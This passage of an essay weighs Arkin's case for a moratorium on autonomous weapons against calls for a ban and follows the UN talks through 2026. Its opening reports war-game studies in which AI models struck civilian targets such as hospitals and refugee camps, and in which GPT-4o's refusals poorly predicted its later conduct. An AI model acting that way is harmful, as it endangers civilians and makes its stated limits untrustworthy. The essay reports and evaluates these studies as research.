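GPT-4o did less well when it had to choose its own targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which one of three models played six countries over fourteen turns. GPT-4o struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in about a third of its runs, compared with 16.7% for Gemini 2.5 and 66.7% for Llama 3.1. These figures make civilian strikes sound more common than they were. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, and GPT-4o averaged 1.5 civilian strikes per run, or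 about 0.6% of that maximum. Half of the available options were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human players for comparison. Still, GPT-4o's refusals were a poor predictor of its conduct over a long series of decisions.

The most detailed test is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which turned 136 real conflicts since 1945 into anonymous written scenarios, with dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for the answers, and three AI models marked them. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the decisions where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. The ranking should be treated with some caution because the markers were among the nine models tested. Most violations occurred because a model failed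 to identify that a legal rule applied.

These three models run in data centres. A drone without a radio link, like those that hit Zaporizhzhia, would have to carry its model on board. The small models that Li and colleagues ran on a laptop complied only 31.0% to 38.5% of the time. Compressing them to save memory cut this to between 7.5% and 14.5%, and the compressed models still took 17 to 20 seconds per decision. This gap between large and small models may narrow quickly.

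The results also offer some support for Arkin's view that machines should start with narrow situations in interstate war. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 out of 1 for the quality of its tactics in open country and 0.80 in cities, and it did better in wars between states than against insurgents. The other models showed the same pattern, although these scores measure tactics, not obedience to the law.

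*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts based on military law and ethics rules and likewise found "critical gaps". Such tests are still unusual. Shoker and Dorsey note that AI companies' own safety tests leave out international law, and that fixed tests show little about how a model and its operators behave together under pressure.

### The judgment that stays with people

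Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations that Li and colleagues counted, more than any other kind. To mark these answers, the legal experts first turned proportionality into a checklist based on past cases. The models' scores therefore measure how closely they matched a trade-off that people had already worked out. Arkin's governor similarly followed its table. Neither result shows that a machine can solve Sharkey's hard problem by itself.

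Arkin's side could reply that commanders already set limits on civilian deaths for human crews, and a weapon could apply the same limits more consistently. But a convoy worth attacking in the morning may be in retreat by the afternoon, and the weapon would keep using the morning's value until someone corrected it. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* raises a further concern about the people who set these values. It traces the habit of quantifying such decisions back to the Vietnam War and argues that relying too much on computer models can displace the judgment that the law requires.

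An army could avoid most of the problem by sending the weapon only where there are hardly any civilians, such as against tanks in an empty desert. Engineers could plausibly make a machine follow IHL there with a good detector, a map and a short list of prohibitions. But the non-combatants it could spare would then mostly be soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Arkin's governor reclassifies these soldiers as non-combatants and calls for friendly forces to take them prisoner. Other software would have to detect the wound or the raised hands, and none of the recognition tests described here included a surrendering soldier.

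## A moratorium or a ban?

Arkin's fifth premise was that only research can show whether autonomous weapons would protect non-combatants, so a permanent ban would be premature. In the meantime, he wanted a moratorium to keep them off the battlefield. How far this differs from a ban depends on what the moratorium would halt and what would end it.

### The terms of the moratorium

Arkin asked for a moratorium at least three times, first in the 2013 essay. He asked again in December 2015, when he debated Stephen Goose, director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, in *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, published in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. He was still asking for one in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, which the Boston Globe published on 26 October 2020.

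| Year | What the moratorium would halt | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Deployment | Proof that the weapons meet international standards |
| 2015 | Development and deployment | Agreed definitions, and an answer on whether the weapons can spare non-combatants |
| 2020 | Release into warfare | Proof that the weapons are safe and cause fewer non-combatant casualties than soldiers do |

The 2015 version is hard to reconcile with the other two. Only research could end the moratorium, but a halt to development, read literally, would stop much of that research. The versions are compatible if "development" means building weapons for armies to use and "research" means laboratory work like Arkin's simulated drone. Arkin probably meant this, because the same article calls for a "robust research agenda". But a simulation cannot prove that a weapon spares civilians in a real war, so at some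 point researchers would have to build the weapon and test it. Heyns's 2013 report, which Arkin endorsed, listed testing among the activities that states should suspend.

Arkin's condition for ending the moratorium also changed. In 2013 it was mainly legal, but by 2020 he wanted robots to cause fewer non-combatant casualties than soldiers do. The later condition is a better test of his argument, because a weapon can obey the rule of proportionality and still kill many civilians. He also said in 2020 that if the technology could not reduce collateral damage, "then indeed it should be banned".

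Arkin set no deadline for the research, however, and named nobody to judge the results. If each army judged its own robots, any government could end the moratorium for its own army when it wanted to. *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*, a proposal from 2019, was somewhat firmer. It suggested a time-limited moratorium on autonomous weapons that target people. Arkin wrote it with researchers who disagreed with him, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who favoured a ban.

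### Would a ban stop the research?

Goose (2015) thought a ban would not affect most research. In *Remarks to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*, Goose told AI researchers that the ban should cover only technology that has no use outside fully autonomous weapons, or that its makers explicitly intend for such weapons.

Arkin's ethical governor would fall under this ban, because he designed it for robots that kill by themselves. But the same software could advise people instead, and Arkin suggested in 2015 that ethical advisers for soldiers might be worth building. An army could run one alongside its drone crews, record which attacks it would have blocked, and compare them with the attacks the crews carried out. This would provide much of the missing comparison between people and machines without letting a machine fire. It would not test Arkin's claim that a robot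 can risk waiting or moving closer, because an adviser does neither.

The ban would therefore stop less of the research than Arkin feared, but it might still make the rest harder to fund. The US Army funded part of his work, and armies could lose interest in software they may never put in a weapon.

### Precision bombs and existing law

Arkin thought Human Rights Watch's support for precision-guided bombs in cities contradicted its call for a ban on autonomous weapons. In 2015 he described these weapons as, in effect, "mobile precision-guided munitions".

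The analogy leaves out who chooses the target. A guided bomb is more likely than an unguided one to hit the target a person has chosen, but an autonomous weapon makes part of that choice itself. Accurate guidance does not help when the wrong building is chosen, as with the missiles that struck the school in Minab. Arkin replied in 2020 that the next generation of these weapons would be guided towards avoiding civilian casualties as well as towards the target.

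Human Rights Watch's positions on guided bombs and autonomous weapons are consistent. Armies already had guided bombs in 2003 and knew how accurate they were. A duty to use the available weapon that least endangers civilians does not imply a duty to develop every weapon that might endanger them less. If research showed that robots killed fewer civilians, though, the group would have to explain why it preferred weapons that killed more.

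Arkin also thought existing IHL covered autonomous weapons adequately, "at least at first glance", and that lawmakers should change it only if someone showed otherwise. He wrote that IHL already forbids developing or using these weapons until they can demonstrate adequate distinction and proportionality. If so, his moratorium would add very little, but he made the law sound stricter than it is. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful, but each government checks its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States never joined the protocol. By 2020 Arkin himself was writing that the conventions had not kept pace with new technology.

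### Waiting and enforcement

Goose rejected any policy of "wait and see". In his half of the Communications of the ACM debate, he warned that the weapons would spread quickly and that nobody could then get rid of them. He appealed to the precautionary principle, under which those who want to do something risky must first show that it is safe. He admitted that there was no proof either way about whether technology could solve the problems.

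Much of this does not count against Arkin, whose moratorium also puts the burden of proof on the weapons and, if it worked, would keep them out of arsenals. Goose's better argument is about what happens after the moratorium. He expected that an army allowed to use the weapons only in certain places or for certain purposes would be tempted to use them elsewhere in an emergency. If a robot passed its tests guarding an empty border and the moratorium ended for that task, a general who was losing a city would have the robots in store and an obvious reason to send them in. That possibility is a serious problem for Arkin's plan, which depends on keeping the robots in narrow situations.

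Moshe Vardi, the magazine's editor-in-chief, doubted both men. In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he granted that robots might technically be able to spare civilians, but thought military designers would keep working mainly on making weapons deadlier. He was just as sceptical that anyone could ban the technology.

Arkin thought so too. He compared a ban on autonomous weapons to a ban on artillery or cruise missiles, and recalled that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139. Goose answered with more recent examples. In 1995 states agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely. The United States opposed the prohibition at first, but governments came to believe that their own forces would be safer if nobody had such lasers. Goose also had the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions in mind when he argued that a ban stigmatises a weapon,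 so even countries outside the treaty largely comply for fear of condemnation.

Stigma has limits, however. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. Armies may also want autonomy more than they wanted blinding lasers, because autonomous drones can operate without a radio link that an enemy could jam.

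Wendell Wallach, from whose book Arkin took the idea of bounded morality, supports a ban but explained why it would be unusually hard to write and enforce. In *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, he pointed out that lethal autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon. A landmine is easy to define, and its use is easy to prove. A robot that needs permission to fire may differ from one that does not by a few lines of code, which its owner can remove before an inspection and put back later. After the Zaporizhzhia attack, investigators had to infer from wreckage how the drones worked, and experts still disagree about whether to call them autonomous.

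Wallach described a walking robot that carries explosives to a fixed location, a military outpost that becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is on its way. A treaty could require someone to check the location before the explosion, but the same rule would apply to many cruise missiles, and states would refuse to give those up. He proposed starting from the principle that only moral agents should decide whether people live or die, then allowing exceptions, such as defences against incoming missiles. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to show that the weapon was controllable.

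These problems make a moratorium as hard to enforce as a ban, because inspectors would have to look for the same code in either case. Arkin's objection therefore supports the moratorium he proposes over a ban only if governments would accept a temporary halt more readily than a permanent one. He admitted in 2013 that even a moratorium was "hard to envision".

### Who answers for a robot's mistakes?

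Some objections, including one about accountability, would remain even if robots killed fewer civilians. Sharkey argued that a robot cannot answer for what it does and that it would be hard to decide which person should. Human Rights Watch called this the "accountability gap", and Goose said a court might struggle to hold the operator, the superior officer, the programmer or the manufacturer responsible.

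Arkin's rule that a human being must always answer for the weapon covers scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers. It does not set out how a court would choose among them after a mistake.

A robot guarding a base might shoot a shepherd because it mistook his staff for a rifle. If the commander had relied on good test results, the programmer had followed the specification, and the manufacturer had reported a small error rate, a court might convict nobody, because war crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness. But a human sentry who made the same honest mistake might not be guilty either. Using a robot makes it harder to hold someone responsible mainly when somebody was careless, because the many people who share the work can blame each other.

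The philosopher Vincent Müller thinks the weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable, and in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* (2016) he also predicts that they would reduce suffering in war overall. A robot can record what it detected and who gave it which orders, but the army that owns the robot also controls the record. Governments could close much of the accountability gap without a ban, but they would need new rules to make one commander answerable for each weapon and to pay compensation regardless of fault.

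### Dignity and the public conscience

The objection from dignity applies regardless of what robots do to civilians. Robert Sparrow, one of Arkin's earliest organised opponents, conceded in *Robots and Respect* that the case for letting machines choose targets in restricted settings is stronger than most critics admit, but he still wanted to prohibit such weapons. In his view, the rule of distinction rests on respect for people as well as on the number of lives it saves. He argued that soldiers owe some respect even to the enemies they may lawfully kill, and that handing the killing to a machine fails to show it.

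Sparrow acknowledged that this argument works best if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool that soldiers use to kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, as it does with the treatment of corpses. Arkin's robots are tools in this sense, since he denied that they are moral agents. Sparrow thought the weaker version of the argument still justified a prohibition.

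Thomas Simpson and Müller defended autonomous weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They argued that the moral question is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and that some would. Similarly, regulators approve drugs that will harm a few patients, as long as the risk is low enough and fairly distributed. Simpson and Müller concluded that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make the weapons.

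If autonomous weapons do lower the risk to non-combatants, then non-combatants have an obvious reason to side with Simpson and Müller. Sparrow is also concerned about enemy soldiers, whom Arkin's argument mostly leaves out until they are wounded or surrender. But an artillery crew may also kill soldiers whom nobody has looked at individually, so if respect requires personal attention to each enemy, it rules out much of ordinary warfare. Sparrow can avoid this result by relying on convention, since people have long accepted artillery and many do not accept robots. His case then depends partly on what people think, as the Martens clause does.

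Other surveys besides Arkin's have found opposition to autonomous weapons. Goose cited a University of Massachusetts poll in which two-thirds of Americans aware of the issue were opposed, with the strongest opposition among people with military ties. Stop Killer Robots' *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021) cites Ipsos surveys released in 2019 and 2020, in which more than three in five people opposed such weapons. These results matter for the Martens clause, but Arkin defended only weapons that had been shown to spare civilians, and people who object to autonomous weapons in general might think differently about those.

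The ban on blinding lasers suggests that, despite Arkin's doubts, the clause can be useful before lawyers agree on its meaning. Goose recalled that governments widely invoked the public conscience to justify that treaty.

### What governments have done since

No international moratorium followed. States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the result a good enough basis for negotiations.

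The campaign's demands have changed. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* describes a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It defines an autonomous weapon as one whose sensors, after a person has activated it, determine exactly what it attacks, when and where. This definition is almost as broad as Arkin's and would include Phalanx, the ship-mounted gun that Human Rights Watch once classed as merely automatic. The treaty would prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, such as those whose area or time of operation nobody can limit. It would also prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, even those under human control.

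The campaign would allow weapons that attack missiles or vehicles, provided that their users understood how they worked and where they would operate. Arkin could accept much of this. But the missions he proposed in 2015 included clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. In all of them the robot would target people, and he and the campaign still disagree about allowing that.

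In November 2026, CCW members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that about 100 states supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US delegation proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

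Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and to the word "negotiate" on the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the drafts changed. Løvold campaigns for a treaty and blames both countries. Early in the week, most states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

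The states adopted the weaker text. Experts now have two years to draw up rules, and the states have not decided whether these will be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Unlike the 2023 mandate, which called only for the elements of an instrument, the new one calls for the instrument itself. But it does not require anyone to stop developing or using autonomous weapons while the experts work, so it is not the moratorium Arkin wanted either. The Pentagon is already setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

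Some campaigners want to leave the CCW and write a treaty elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines after the CCW failed to ban them in the 1990s, and by the time Wallach wrote, 162 countries had joined the resulting treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not need Russian or American consent, but it would bind either country only if that country joined.
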